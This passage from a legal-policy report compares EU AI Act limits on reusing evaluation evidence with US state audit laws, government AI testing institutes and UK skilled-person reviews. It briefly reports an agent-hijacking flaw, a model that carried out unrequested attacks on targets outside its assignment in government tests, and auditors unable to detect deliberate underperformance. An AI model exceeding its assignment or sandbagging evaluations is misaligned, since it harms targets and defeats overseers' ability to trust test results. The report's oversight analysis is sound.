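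The two additions in the Digital Markets Act are specific. For merger control, the Commission may also use what large platforms report about planned acquisitions, and for data protection, it may use their audited descriptions of consumer profiling. EU legislators can therefore expressly allow a second regulator to use information when they want to, which makes it harder to read a general permission into the AI Act.

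The Digital Services Act's limit on use is less protective than the AI Act's in one respect. It leaves out Article 72, so it does not expressly cover what the Commission's outside experts find, though those experts have a duty of secrecy. The AI Act's limit covers the findings of experts appointed under Article 75a(7).

### Four cases on evidence and leads

The distinction between evidence and leads comes from *Dow Benelux* (Case 85/87), decided in 1989. The Commission had inspected the company in 1987 over suspected cartels in PVC and polyethylene, and Dow objected that the suspicion came from an earlier inquiry into a different plastic. The Court of Justice agreed that the Commission could rely on evidence from an inspection only for the purposes it had stated. Otherwise, a company would have to defend itself against charges it had no reason to expect when the inspectors arrived. But the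 Commission could open a new inquiry to check or complete information it "happened to obtain" in an earlier one, because forbidding this would hinder its work more than was necessary to protect the company.

Three years later, the *Spanish banks* case (C-67/91) applied similar reasoning to information that one authority passes to another. The Commission had collected information from Spanish private banks and sent it to Spain's competition authority, as the law then required, and the authority used it in a case against the banks. The Court of Justice held that the authority could not use the information as evidence, even to enforce EU competition law, because the banks had given it to the Commission for a different procedure. The authority could still take the information into account when deciding whether to open its own case, but it then had to gather the proof itself.

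In *SEP* (C-36/92 P, 1994), the court doubted that such a rule always protects a company well enough. SEP, which bought gas for Dutch power stations, refused to show the Commission its contract with the Norwegian supplier Statoil because it feared that the Commission would forward it to the Dutch government, which part-owned Statoil's competitor Gasunie. The same ministry dealt with competition and with Gasunie's commercial policy, so its officials could hardly forget Statoil's prices when working on that policy. SEP lost and had to give the Commission the contract, but the court held that before forwarding such a document, the Commission must hear the company and adopt a reasoned decision that the company can challenge.

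In *Deutsche Bahn* (C-583/13 P, 2015), the Court of Justice limited what counts as a chance discovery. The Commission inspected the German railway company in March 2011 over discounts on electricity for trains. Before the inspection, officials had told the inspectors about a separate complaint that the company's subsidiary DUSS was obstructing competitors at freight terminals. The inspectors found documents about DUSS, and the Commission ordered two further inspections on that subject. The Court annulled both orders. It held that the Commission may brief its inspectors only on the subject of the inspection, because documents they have been told to look out for are not found by chance.

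Together, these judgments let an authority act on a lead but require it to collect the evidence again under the right legal basis. In a later case about the PVC cartel, *Limburgse Vinyl Maatschappij* (2002), the Court of Justice confirmed that the authority can ask again for a document it obtained in an earlier inquiry. Otherwise, companies could protect themselves by handing over proof of all their other offences during the first inquiry.

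*Deutsche Bahn* could make it harder to use what outside experts find. Suppose the AI Office hires an expert to test a chatbot's image filter, and an official mentions to her that the Commission's competition department is also interested in the company's prices. If she then brings back an email about prices, the company can argue that she was looking for it. The instructions in her contract should therefore match the stated subject of the inquiry, and officials should not brief her informally on anything else.

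Accidental finds are more likely in AI testing than in a cartel inspection. An inspector can put aside a folder with an unrelated title, but an expert who tries thousands of unusual requests to see how a chatbot fails does not know what will come up. The AI Office could describe the inquiry broadly to allow for this, but if the description is too broad, the company will not know what it has to answer.

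### Sharing with national authorities

The AI Office's duty under Article 75a(7) to share experts' findings with national authorities is compatible with Article 75a(8) if those authorities use the findings to apply the AI Act. For example, if an expert finds that a chatbot ranks job applicants from some countries lower, a national authority may use the finding against an employer who relies on the chatbot, because the authority is still applying the AI Act, even though to a different company.

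The difficulty arises when an authority enforces more than one law. Under Article 74(8) of the AI Act, data protection authorities may supervise certain AI systems that police forces use. Such an authority could receive a test record for that work and notice that it shows a breach of privacy law. The authority may use the record to enforce the AI Act, but *Spanish banks* suggests that for the privacy breach it may open a case but must collect its own evidence.

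*SEP* also suggests that "shall be shared" is not quite absolute. The old duty to forward documents under competition law was mandatory too, and the court still required the Commission to hear the company before sending its business secrets. The AI Office should probably do the same when a record contains information such as the design of an unreleased product. It can also leave out what the recipient doesn't need, because only "relevant" authorities are entitled to the information.

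Article 77 goes further than Article 75a(7). It gives national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, a right to information that a market surveillance authority holds under the AI Act, if they need it for their own work. Before July 2026, this right covered only certain high-risk AI systems. The amended article drops that restriction but requires the bodies to ask the authority instead of the company. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

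It is uncertain whether Article 77 binds the AI Office. The Act defines a market surveillance authority as a national authority, which the AI Office is not. The Council of the EU's collection of comments shows that Austria noticed the problem during the negotiations and asked for an express clause, but the final Article 75d does not contain one. However, recital 33 gives the AI Office the same role and responsibilities as a market surveillance authority. A court would probably avoid ruling that Article 77 does not apply to the AI Office, because an equality body could then obtain records about a small firm's recruitment tool but not about the most widely used chatbots.

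Article 75a(8) should not prevent this access. Helping rights bodies do their work is one of the purposes the AI Act sets, and Article 77(1b) provides for exchanges needed to enforce "the respective other Union legislation" as well as the AI Act.

It is less clear whether the rights body may then use the records as evidence. The company would cite *Spanish banks*, where a duty to send information did not give the recipient a right to rely on it. The body could answer that the duty in that case was meant to involve national authorities in the Commission's procedures, while Article 77 is meant to help the body with its own cases. That is the better argument, but until a court accepts it, a cautious body would also use its own powers to ask the company for the records.

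### One set of test records

Suppose the AI Office investigates whether a chatbot has adequate safeguards against making nude images of real people. It orders the company to open the system, and an outside expert examines the records of 2,000 internal tests. She finds that the filter failed 300 times and that managers knew. The records also show that:

- the chatbot's voice mode does not tell callers that they are speaking to a machine
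- the company used customers' private photographs in the tests without a legal basis
- a manager agreed with a competitor to charge business customers the same price
- an employee made a nude image of a colleague and threatened to publish it

The table separates what the texts settle from what a lawyer would have to infer.

| Use of the records | What the text settles | What remains to infer | Result |
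|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that the filter was inadequate | This is the purpose of the inquiry | Nothing | Allowed |
| Prove the breach in the voice mode | It falls under the same Regulation | Whether the rights of defence require a fresh request | Allowed, though the company could object |
| Act against the misuse of customers' photographs | Article 77 gives rights bodies access | Whether it binds the AI Office and permits use as evidence | Access probably allowed, use as evidence unsettled |
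| Act against the price agreement | Competition law is not the purpose of the AI Act | Whether a tip-off counts as use | Evidence barred, tip-off probably allowed |
| Prosecute the employee | Article 75a(8) has no exception for crime | Whether a tip-off or a judge's request changes this | Unsettled |
| Make policy | Guidelines on the AI Act serve its purpose | Whether officials may use anonymous totals for other laws | Allowed for the AI Act, otherwise unsettled |
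| Publish the expert's results | Secrecy and the limit on use both prevent it | Whether she may publish her method | Results barred, method unsettled |
| Send the records to a foreign AI institute | Article 78(5) covers foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements | Whether an institute without regulatory powers qualifies | Unsettled |

The company could object to the second use because an information request must state its purpose, and the AI Office asked about images. In *Dow Benelux* the court relied on the inspection's stated purpose as well as the clause limiting use. The AI Act's wider clause weakens the objection but may not remove it. The AI Office can easily avoid the objection by sending a second request that names the voice mode and asks for the same records.

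For the price agreement, Article 74(2) of the AI Act requires market surveillance authorities to report each year any information that may interest competition authorities. The Act therefore provides for some leads to be passed on, although it is again uncertain whether the duty covers the AI Office. The Commission also enforces competition law, so the records might not have to leave the Commission. Article 75a(8) limits use rather than disclosure, so it still stops the competition department from treating the email as proof.

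The crime is the hardest case. Article 78(4) preserves duties to provide information under national criminal law, but it is an exception to the secrecy rules in Article 78, not to Article 75a(8). In *Zwartveld* (1990), a Dutch judge investigating fraud in the fishing trade asked for the Commission's inspection reports, and the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to cooperate. However, that dispute concerned the Commission's privileges, not a clause that limits use. The AI Office could probably alert the police, who could then get the records from the company with a warrant. If the employee was about to publish the image, a court would be very unlikely to blame an official for alerting the police.

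Officials may use the findings to write guidance on image filters and to carry out the AI Act's regular review of its list of prohibited practices. Proposing a new copyright law is a different purpose. A statistic such as "filters failed in 15% of tests across six companies" might no longer count as information collected from any one company, but with so few companies a specialist could guess which ones raised the average.

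The AI Office has more freedom to publish than its expert. It must publish its decisions, including penalties, while taking account of confidential information. The general law on product checks also lets authorities publish what users need to know for their protection, and Article 75a(1) extends that rule to the AI Office. So the office could warn the public about the chatbot, but the expert could not describe her results in a journal. She can still use a general technique for getting past image filters that she knew before her appointment, but probably not one she worked out from the company's source code.

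Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but does not regulate companies, so it fits poorly under Article 78(5). The AI Office might still consult the institute's specialists to interpret the records, since that would serve the Office's own inquiry, or appoint them as experts under Article 75a(7) if they qualify as independent. The Office could not send the records simply to help the institute advise the British government, unless the company agreed.

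### The data protection principle of the same name

Data protection law also has a principle called purpose limitation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation and a parallel regulation for EU institutions, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in a way incompatible with them. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, in the version published by the Future of Life Institute, confirms that data protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act.

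Data protection law protects the people in the customers' photographs, while Article 75a(8) mainly protects the company that handed over the records. Both rules apply to the photographs, but only Article 75a(8) applies to a table of failure rates, because the table contains no personal data.

The two rules can also lead to different results. Data protection law allows compatible new uses and is relatively lenient toward research and statistics, while Article 75a(8) has no such allowance. Conversely, Article 75a(8) permits the AI Office to reuse the photographs in a second AI Act inquiry, but under data protection law the Office would still have to show that it needed them and that blurred copies would not be enough. The company can agree to let another regulator use its business records, but it cannot agree on behalf of the customers.

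### How strict the limit should be

One argument for a strict limit is that it encourages companies to be candid. Much of the useful evidence about AI comes from tests that a company chooses to run and results it chooses to record, whereas in a cartel case the documents usually exist before the inspectors arrive. If engineers expect every failed test to reach privacy, consumer and competition authorities, their lawyers may tell them to test less or keep vaguer notes. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, and the Act does require providers to run some tests and keep some records.

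The rights of defence are a stronger reason for the limit. A company compelled to answer questions about image filters has had no chance to consider, or take advice on, how its answers would look in a price-fixing case. The February draft of the amendments would also have stopped the AI Office from demanding legally privileged and journalistic material. The final Article 75d contains no such clause, although recital 33 requires the office to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The limit on use is more important because there are fewer express limits on collection.

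Another concern is specific to the Commission, which also enforces competition and platform law, conducts trade negotiations and funds European AI projects. An American provider might worry, as SEP did about the Dutch ministry, that officials who have read its technical secrets will remember them when doing this other work.

The main argument against a strict limit is that it can leave one regulator unaware of harm that another has already found. In the example, customers' photographs remain in the company's test system until a data protection authority discovers them independently, which could take years. The public would struggle to accept that a European authority knew and did nothing. Duplicate requests also cost money, and a smaller national authority may lack the skill to ask for the right record.

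Letting authorities pass on leads but not evidence solves most of this. The second authority learns of the problem, and the company gets a proper chance to respond under the second law. The approach fails if the company deletes the records before the second request arrives, or if the second authority has no power to obtain them from a company abroad. The AI Office cannot fully prevent such deletion, because Article 75a(6) lets it order a company to keep data only for assessing compliance with the AI Act. An express duty to pass on signs of serious harm, together with a power to freeze the records briefly for the second authority, would solve the problem without giving up the limit on evidence.

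### Remedies for misuse

A company can ask the EU courts to annul a decision that relies on evidence the Commission was not allowed to use. The court normally disregards that evidence and checks whether the rest is enough to support the decision. If the AI Office wrongly used one email but also had 300 failed tests to prove the breach, a fine would probably stand. The remedy is more useful when the misuse comes early, as in *Deutsche Bahn*, where the court annulled the inspection orders themselves.

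Disclosure is harder to undo, so the courts have tried to let companies object in advance. In *AKZO Chemie* (1986), the Commission gave AKZO's documents to a competitor that had complained about it, before AKZO could go to court. The Court of Justice annulled the decision to disclose them, but by then the competitor had read them. *SEP* later required the Commission to hear the company before transferring documents to national authorities as well.

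A company or individual can also claim damages. The best-known case is that of Stanley Adams, who gave the Commission documents about his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The Commission let the company see papers that identified him as the source, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985 the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay only half his losses because it held him partly responsible for them. His case was about secrecy, but a company complaining of misuse would also have to show what loss the second use had caused. Loss is easier to show if a competitor has copied a design than if an official has only read about it.

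People whose personal data the AI Office misuses can complain to the European Data Protection Supervisor. If an expert uses a provider's secrets in her own business, the AI Office would mainly have to rely on its contract with her, because the AI Act sets no fine for her. The contract should set a penalty and let the office inspect her copies of the provider's information.

Misuse is hardest to prove when officials conceal where a lead came from. If a competition inspector asks unusually precise questions, the company may suspect that they came from its AI test records but have no document to show it. The AI Office could reduce this suspicion by recording the date, recipient and original source of every tip it passes on. A court could then check whether the authority that received the tip gathered its own evidence afterwards or copied what it was given.

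## Outside auditors in American and British AI oversight

Many of the largest providers that the AI Office supervises are American and also face oversight at home. Illinois will require them to hire an auditor, and California has begun to regulate the auditors. The American and British governments also run institutes that test new models, but only if the developer agrees.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

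On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the first American state to require annual independent audits of frontier AI developers. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California and New York already had laws based on the same template, but without the audit requirement.

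As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall into the AI Act's strictest class but outside the Illinois law. The audit duty applies to developers of covered models if they and their affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

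The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028. From that date, large developers must also have a published "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model that causes more than $1 billion of damage. An auditor who started work that month would have almost nothing to check. The Act sets no deadline for audit reports, so the first ones may not appear until late 2028.

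Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The developer cannot hire a firm if either has a financial interest in the other. The firm's staff may have conflicts of interest, as long as the report discloses them. Unlike the AI Act, the Illinois law has no rule on ties to competitors. A developer may keep the same auditor indefinitely.

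The auditor must determine whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. Suppose a company's framework requires a senior safety officer to approve a release in writing if the model completes more than 10 of 40 hacking tasks. The auditor examines five releases and finds that one model completed 20 tasks, but the officer didn't sign the approval until two weeks after launch. If the auditor considers this a material deviation, she must describe and explain it, though she may still conclude that the company substantially complied.

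The Act lets each developer define its own thresholds. If the framework had set the threshold at 35 tasks, the same release would have needed no approval, and the auditor would have had no deviation to report. An expert evaluating the model for the European Commission could still report that 35 was far too high.

The Illinois law requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its own models, so the audit covers them too. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The AI Act is less clear about internal use, because its application to unreleased models is disputed.

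### What the auditor sees and what the state receives

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for her work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may make her read them on its premises, restrict her notes and forbid copies. The Act does not mention running tests on the model. She could argue that "materials" includes the model, but the developer could reply that an audit of compliance needs only the records. If the records show that a model failed 38 of 40 tasks, she may be unable to find out whether it was deliberately underperforming.

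Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. The best current practice reaches level 1. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An Illinois auditor with a cooperative client might reach level 2, because she examines the whole organisation's controls. A developer that gave her only documents could probably satisfy the Act at a lower level. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, which is a weakness of any yearly report.

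The report goes to the developer first. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. It may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cyber security, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Even if the two authorities ask for the report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. Yet its rules on public records exempt any unredacted report they hold, so the legislators seem to have expected them to obtain one sometimes, perhaps in a lawsuit.

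An expert appointed under the EU AI Act reports to the European Commission, and the provider may see the findings only later. In Illinois, the company knows everything in the auditor's report, but the state may not know all of it.

The Illinois law restricts disclosure much more than use. It exempts unredacted reports and the auditor's working papers from public records requests, but has no equivalent of Article 75a(8) of the EU's AI Act. If a report revealed that a developer had misled its customers, the Illinois law would not stop the attorney general from using it in a consumer protection case. The developer's main protection is its right to redact, which keeps some information from officials altogether. The auditor is bound by whatever confidentiality terms the developer imposes.

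Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include breaking one's own framework and failing to have the audit done. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of yearly revenue, while the EU AI Act allows fines of at least 3% for model providers. A developer that expected a very damaging audit might find it cheaper to skip one, although the missing report would be obvious.

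### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require an audit. As amended, it uses much the same definitions, thresholds and structure as the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Under the provisions the two laws share, a developer describes its approach to using outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and reports how far they were involved with each new model. A company that used no outsiders could probably comply with these provisions by saying so. New York has given oversight to an office in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers.

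California's frontier AI law of 2025 does not require audits either. But on 9 September 2026 the state enacted two laws on AI auditors. The first, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The register will carry a statement that listing is not an endorsement.

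"State law" here probably means California law, because auditors must list the California laws under which they work. A firm that audited a San Francisco laboratory only under Illinois law might therefore not have to register.

AB 1405 does not require any company to have an audit, and it gives auditors no right of access. The auditor's report must state which matters she could not assess and where she lacked evidence or access. That would be useful to a regulator, but the law requires her to give the report only to the company, which may have caused the gaps.

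The legislature weakened the independence rules before passing the bill. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could join the company the day after finishing. The law still bars people from auditing a company within 12 months of having material responsibility there for the subject of the audit.

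The draft also prohibited auditors from disclosing confidential information, with some exceptions. The enacted text does not limit what auditors may do with what they learn. Confidentiality will therefore depend mostly on the contract with the company, and on professional rules if the auditor is an accountant. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the law's independence requirements, and the state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. Large accounting firms will probably find it easier to comply than a small AI testing lab would.

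The second law, SB 813, creates a more selective category called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating them, covering technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, called the framework voluntary. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) confirms that no company has to hire such an organisation before releasing a model. (GovBuddy's own summary describes a new state commission, which the enacted law does not create.)

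A verification organisation may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but may not tie the fee to the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but it does not have to report what it found at any company. The agency must set up a procedure for suspending organisations for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cyber security.

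Companies have one legal incentive to take part. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case. Its value as evidence depends on how demanding the standard is. The working groups that advise on these standards must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, who know what is technically feasible but whose employers would benefit from an easy test.

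Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. California now has parts of this system, since it can remove auditors from the register and will be able to withdraw a designation. But AB 1405 provides for investigations only after someone reports an auditor. A company pleased with a lenient audit is unlikely to report the auditor, so most reports would have to come from the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects against retaliation.

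### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The companies would presumably choose and pay their own auditors. Auditors would have only the access their contracts gave them, and the government could act on a bad report only under existing laws.

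The accord probably cannot replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules only if that document requires audits at least as strict, and the accord does not require audits because companies may abandon it. If Congress or a federal agency made the accord's audits compulsory and strict enough, developers could ask to follow the federal rules instead.

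Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this for the whole industry in an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. It is unclear whether any evaluator had started work under these pledges by December 2026.

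An embedded evaluator could notice things that a yearly auditor would miss. If a laboratory's engineers routinely switch off a monitoring tool because it slows their experiments, someone who works beside them for three months will probably see it happen, while an auditor reading the written procedure may not. But the company can ask the evaluator to leave unless it has signed a contract that prevents this. A pledge to host evaluators also leaves the scope of their work and their right to publish to negotiation.

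### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The two governments choose and pay the testers, so the testers do not rely on developers for their salaries. However, neither body can order a company to give it access to an unreleased model, so testing requires the developer's consent. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release.

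OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this cooperation had led CAISI to find two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could take control of the computer it was using about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day, far less time than formal proceedings under the AI Act would normally take.

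In September 2026, the British institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the filters against hacking requests turned off, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

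Those numbers come from a version that ordinary customers do not get, so they are stronger evidence about the model than about the product. The report came out on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. The institute could advise OpenAI and the British government and publish its findings. A tester with legal powers might have been no quicker, but its findings could have led to an order delaying the release.

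The institutes also test models together through an international network. Adan and colleagues studied the roles of all ten network members in the network's three published joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Singapore and Britain led the 2025 exercise on AI agents. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks for it on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran a model.

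The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran tests in these exercises that others had designed. This gives its staff useful practice, but designing tests matters more for its own enforcement, because a company will challenge the choice of tasks and tools before it challenges the calculations.

### When access depends on consent

A company that has agreed to testing can usually decline to submit its next model. Illinois will require developers to have an auditor but will let them change auditors every year. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, a provider can stop an evaluation only by persuading a court.

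The possibility of losing access can influence testers even without a threat. Adan and colleagues ask whether evaluators can choose their targets without the provider's approval, publish freely, keep testing from one model to the next, and test aggressively without risking their access. A government institute has more bargaining power than a small non-profit because companies value good relations with governments. But it also wants access to the next model, and ministers who hope to attract AI investment may prefer not to upset a developer.

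The agreement between the two sides determines who controls publication, and it is rarely public. The Astra results show that unwelcome findings can become public even when a company cooperates. Outsiders still cannot tell how many other findings the institute has left out, or whether it did so at a company's request.

Britain has no law specifically on frontier models, so a voluntary test may reveal a danger without establishing any breach. The finding can still have legal effects elsewhere. From 2027, Illinois will prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. If a developer called its model safe after an institute had told it otherwise, the attorney general could use the institute's report as evidence. A published result could also lead the AI Office to start its own evaluation. Companies know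 this and may be more cautious about what they let testers publish as a result.

The best argument for voluntary testing is that it gives outsiders access early, while the developer can still change the model easily. Developers and testers can also agree on a test in a few days, without a formal decision or a dispute over legal powers. Engineers may be more open with an institute that cannot fine their employer. They might show it a half-finished model or a failed safeguard that they would reveal to a regulator only after consulting lawyers.

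These advantages depend on the company wanting to know what the tests would show. A developer whose own tests look bad and whose competitor is about to release a better model has the strongest reason to refuse outside testing, and its model may be the one that needs it most. Even a willing company may give testers too little time, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Voluntary testing is therefore better suited to finding problems than to deciding whether a company has obeyed the law. Voluntary testing and compulsory access can also support each other. A provider that knows the Commission can order access has good reason to agree to a quick informal test first, and an institute that has already tested a model can tell a regulator where to look, if its agreement with the developer allows that.

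| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | Access | Who receives the report | Limit on use | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models: Article 92(2) | The Commission, probably from the EU budget | By order | The Commission | Secrecy and general legal principles | No known appointment |
| EU, AI systems: Article 75a(7) | The AI Office, probably from the EU budget | By order | The AI Office, which shares relevant findings with national authorities | Purpose of the AI Act | No known appointment |
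| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | Right to necessary materials | The developer, with redacted copies for the state and the public | No general limit | Audits start in 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | The company | No right | The company | None in the law | Register due by 2029 |
| California, SB 813 | The company, if it wants an assessment | No right | Not specified | None in the law | Criteria due by 2028 |
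| New York, RAISE Act | The developer, if it uses outsiders | No audit right | No audit report required | No audit rule | In effect from January 2027 |
| White House accord | Presumably the company | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | Signed, unenforceable |
| Embedded evaluators | To be agreed | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | Pledged, start unclear |
| British and American institutes | The government | By agreement | The institute, which normally informs the developer | By agreement and national law | Testing models |

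## Outside reviewers in financial supervision

Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model only if the developer agrees. By contrast, British financial regulators have been able for more than 20 years to order an outside review of a bank, insurer or broker and make the firm pay for it. This power comes from section 166 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, which calls the reviewer a "skilled person". Two regulators use it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

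### How a section 166 review works

The regulator can order a report on any matter about which it could demand information from the firm, even if it does not suspect a breach. The FCA's *Reports by skilled persons* (2019), a chapter of its rulebook, gives a takeover or a new IT system as possible reasons. The FCA also considers whether the firm's records are reliable, whether the firm would be investigating its own misconduct, and whether FCA staff have the necessary expertise. If the FCA only wants evidence for a possible penalty, it is more likely to use its ordinary investigation powers.

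The FCA normally discusses the scope, likely cost and choice of reviewer with the firm. It then sends a written notice setting out the purpose, scope and timetable. Suppose it worries that a payments company's software misses signs of money laundering. In the notice, it might ask how many customers the software failed to screen last year, how many alerts staff closed without checking, and what the company should change. The company can argue for narrower questions, but the FCA decides which ones to include.

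The reviewer may be an accountant, a lawyer, an actuary or a technical specialist. Usually the firm proposes someone and the regulator approves the choice, though the regulator can name the reviewer or offer a shortlist. The regulator can also hire the reviewer itself, as the FCA may do when a matter is urgent or sensitive, or when one review covers several firms.

| | The firm appoints | The regulator appoints |
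|---|---|---|
| Choice | The firm, with the regulator's approval, or the regulator by nomination | The regulator, sometimes after a tender |
| Payment | The firm pays the reviewer | The regulator can recover the cost from the firm |
| Report | Normally through the firm, which can comment first | Directly to the regulator |
| FCA reviews, 2025/26 | 26 | 5 |
| PRA reviews, 2025/26 | 14 | 0 |

The FCA checks candidates for conflicts of interest, such as when a consultant would be judging a computer system she helped to build. But it may approve the firm's own auditor, because someone who already knows the business may cost less. The EU's AI Act is stricter and requires an expert who evaluates a model for the Commission to be independent of every provider.

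A reviewer hired by the firm could easily start to treat it as a client. The FCA tries to prevent this through the contract, in which the firm must release her from any duty of confidentiality that would stop her talking to the FCA and require her to report serious breaches she comes across. The FCA can enforce these terms itself, and the firm cannot change them without the FCA's consent. The FCA can also ask for any draft the firm received, so officials could see if "unfit for purpose" became "open to improvement" in the final report and ask why.

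The firm, and anyone who provides or once provided it with relevant services, must give the reviewer all the help she reasonably needs. The regulator can ask a court to enforce this duty. Article 92 of the AI Act has no such rule, though one would help when a cloud company or testing contractor holds important records.

The regulator decides how to act on the report. It may want the firm to repair its systems or compensate customers, and may also have a skilled person check that work. Even a report that the FCA commissioned only to diagnose problems can lead to an investigation or enforcement. NPA, a trade body, reproduces a recent case from an FCA report in which whistleblowers' concerns about a firm's leadership led to a section 166 review, and the firm took steps to meet its obligations.

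### What the reviews cost

The FCA ordered 31 reviews in the year to March 2026, 12 of them on financial crime. It completed 19 reviews that year at a total cost of £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) lists one review of an insurance intermediary at about £258,000 and two reviews of insurers at about £367,000 in total, so the other 16 must have averaged about £2.9 million.

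The PRA commissioned 14 reviews in the year to February 2026, at an estimated cost of £7.0 million. In the previous year it commissioned 28, at £22.2 million. It attributed the fall in costs partly to cheaper reviews of firms' regulatory reporting. The PRA's figure covers all reviews commissioned during the year, including unfinished ones, so it is not directly comparable with the FCA's figure for completed reviews.

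The FCA and PRA still rarely appoint reviewers directly. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* records eight new reviews between April and June 2026, none of them contracted by the FCA itself. The Bank of England's *Skilled Persons Reviews commissioned in Q1 2026/27* records four for the PRA between March and May, one of which the PRA contracted directly.

These sums are large for the AI Office, whose whole tender for technical help with general-purpose models is worth €9.08 million, roughly three times the cost of an average FCA review. If evaluations of frontier models cost as much as financial reviews, the AI Office could afford only a few from its own budget, which is a practical reason to charge the provider. The financial reviews offer less evidence about technical testing, since only three of the two regulators' 45 reviews in 2025/26 fell mainly under technology and information management.

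### The RBS report and the ban on disclosure

In January 2014 the FCA appointed Promontory, a consultancy, to examine how Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) had treated struggling small businesses in its Global Restructuring Group. Promontory delivered its report in September 2016 and found widespread inappropriate treatment. The FCA published summaries but said it could not lawfully release the whole report without consent. The House of Commons Treasury Committee obtained a copy and published it in February 2018. That July the FCA announced that it would not discipline the bank or its managers, partly because the law left most of this lending unregulated and so gave the FCA little power to punish the treatment Promontory had found.

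The legal obstacle to publication was section 348 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, which prohibits regulators and skilled persons from disclosing confidential information about anyone's business or other affairs without the consent of the source and, if different, of the person concerned. The same ban applies to anyone who receives the information from them, even third-hand. It does not cover information already lawfully public, or a summary that reveals nothing about a particular person. British law thus settles whether anonymous statistics may be disclosed, a question the AI Act leaves open.

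Section 349 allows exceptions, usually called gateways, for disclosures that help someone carry out a public function and that Treasury regulations permit. The original *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Disclosure of Confidential Information) Regulations 2001* let the regulator disclose information to do its own job and share it with listed bodies for listed functions. They also permitted disclosure for any criminal investigation, in Britain or abroad. The sender can attach conditions on use, which bind most recipients outside the government and the regulators.

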